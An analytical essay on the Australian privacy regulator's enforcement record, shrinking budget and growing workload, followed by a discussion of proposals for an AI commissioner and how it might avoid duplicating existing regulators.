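The OAIC has become more active since Arnold called it timid. On 8 October 2025 the Federal Court gave judgment in the OAIC's case against Australian Clinical Labs over a 2022 data breach. The company paid $5.8 million, which the OAIC describes as the first civil penalties under the Privacy Act. MinterEllison's *Landmark decision* points out that the Act had been in force for 37 years. At the time of the judgment, the OAIC was seeking penalties from Medibank and Optus over breaches that each affected more than 9.5 million people. It also secured a $50 million payment program from Meta, Facebook's owner, through an enforceable undertaking, which is a promise that a court can enforce.

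On 3 December 2026 OAIC (2026) announced its first use of two newer powers, infringement notices and compliance notices. The regulator can use an infringement notice to demand a penalty without first taking the organisation to court, and a compliance notice to tell an organisation to fix a breach. Both suit small, clear breaches, such as a privacy policy that leaves out required information, so they could be useful for enforcing the new rule on automated decisions.

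The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), remains slow. In June 2026 it found that Optus had failed to protect customers who wanted unlisted telephone numbers, according to Telecompaper's *Privacy watchdog finds Optus breached privacy obligations over White Pages*. The OAIC had announced the investigation in August 2021, and the conduct dated from 2015 to 2019. Facial recognition cases can also be slow. The Privacy Commissioner found in November 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings had breached privacy law by using facial recognition in its stores. Bunnings appealed, and a year later the tribunal had heard the case but not decided it, according to the OAIC.

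Individual complaints are also delayed. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, wrote that as of February 2026 the OAIC was unlikely to make substantial progress on a new complaint until six to 12 months after receiving it. She added that some complaints might not justify an investigation even if they established a breach. iTnews' *Privacy watchdog to refocus on "systemic harms and market practices"* reports 3,295 privacy complaints in 2024–25. The OAIC then recorded significant increases in several types of case between July 2025 and March 2026.

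It is sensible for a small office to choose its cases carefully, but this can be hard to distinguish from timidity. After preliminary inquiries, the Privacy Commissioner decided not to investigate the 2025 data breach at the airline Qantas, which affected about five million Australians. The law firm Holding Redlich notes that Qantas had already audited the supplier involved, trained contact centre staff and put controls in its contracts, so the decision has a reasonable explanation. In another case, in September 2026, the Federal Court ordered the Information Commissioner to pay costs over a complaint that the office had not investigated, as Carolino (2026) reported in *Federal Court orders information commissioner to pay costs for not investigating complaint*.

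The budget is moving in the opposite direction from the workload:

| | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental funding | $39.753 million | $36.576 million |
| Average staff | 176 | 175 |

The figures come from IDM's *Funding Squeeze hits OAIC as Privacy Reforms Land* and amount to an 8% cut in funding. From July 2026, changes to money-laundering law also brought more than 100,000 small businesses under the Privacy Act. That is about 570 for every member of the OAIC's staff, who also handle freedom of information. The office must also register and enforce a children's online privacy code, and police the disclosure rule for automated decisions by banks, insurers, employers and government agencies. Asked in 2024 what she would most like to have, Kind replied "an unlimited enforcement budget". In *Australian privacy watchdog sees growing workload, shrinking budget*, Maguire (2026) reports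 that privacy experts warn long-term underfunding could undermine enforcement.

Arnold's complaint about resources therefore holds up better than his complaint about culture. The office won the first penalties in the Act's history, so it is hard to call timid, but it has too few people to bring many such cases.

### Proposals for an AI commissioner

In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission recommended an AI safety commissioner, an independent statutory office that would help existing regulators build technical expertise, monitor how organisations use AI, advise policymakers and issue guidance. Submissions to official inquiries in 2023 and 2024 again called for an AI commissioner.

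The usual objection is that a new body would duplicate existing ones. The Productivity Commission made a similar argument about duplicate rules in its 2025 interim report, which Arnold excerpted in *(Un)Harnessing AI* (2025). It cited the TGA, whose review had found close parallels to all ten mandatory guardrails in existing device regulation. A company selling an AI medical device would have to prove compliance twice, at extra cost and with no change in the outcome.

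That objection is strongest for medical devices, because a specialist regulator already checks them before sale. Recruitment software has no such regulator. The 2021 proposal also avoids much of the duplication, since its commissioner would have supported other regulators instead of taking over their work. A single team able to test models could serve the privacy, consumer and discrimination regulators, none of which could easily afford its own. Funding is a more serious difficulty, because if the government paid for a commissioner by cutting the OAIC again, it would be giving up enforcement for advice.

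The government announced an AI safety regulator in November 2026. It would not necessarily help with a biased recruitment tool or a misused face database, so the older regulators would still need staff who understand AI.

Arnold has no known stated view on an AI commissioner. The closest remark is the opening sentence of the August 2025 post, which describes the Productivity Commission's report as one that "can be read as proposing a looser regulatory framework" and as consistent with the government's enthusiasm for AI. It neither accepts nor rejects the report's argument about duplication. The work on medical devices offers more guidance on designing a new regulator, if its reasoning extends to AI. Bonython and Arnold wanted the TGA to answer to Parliament rather than to a minister's department, and to have a budget that did not depend on recovering costs from the companies it inspected.
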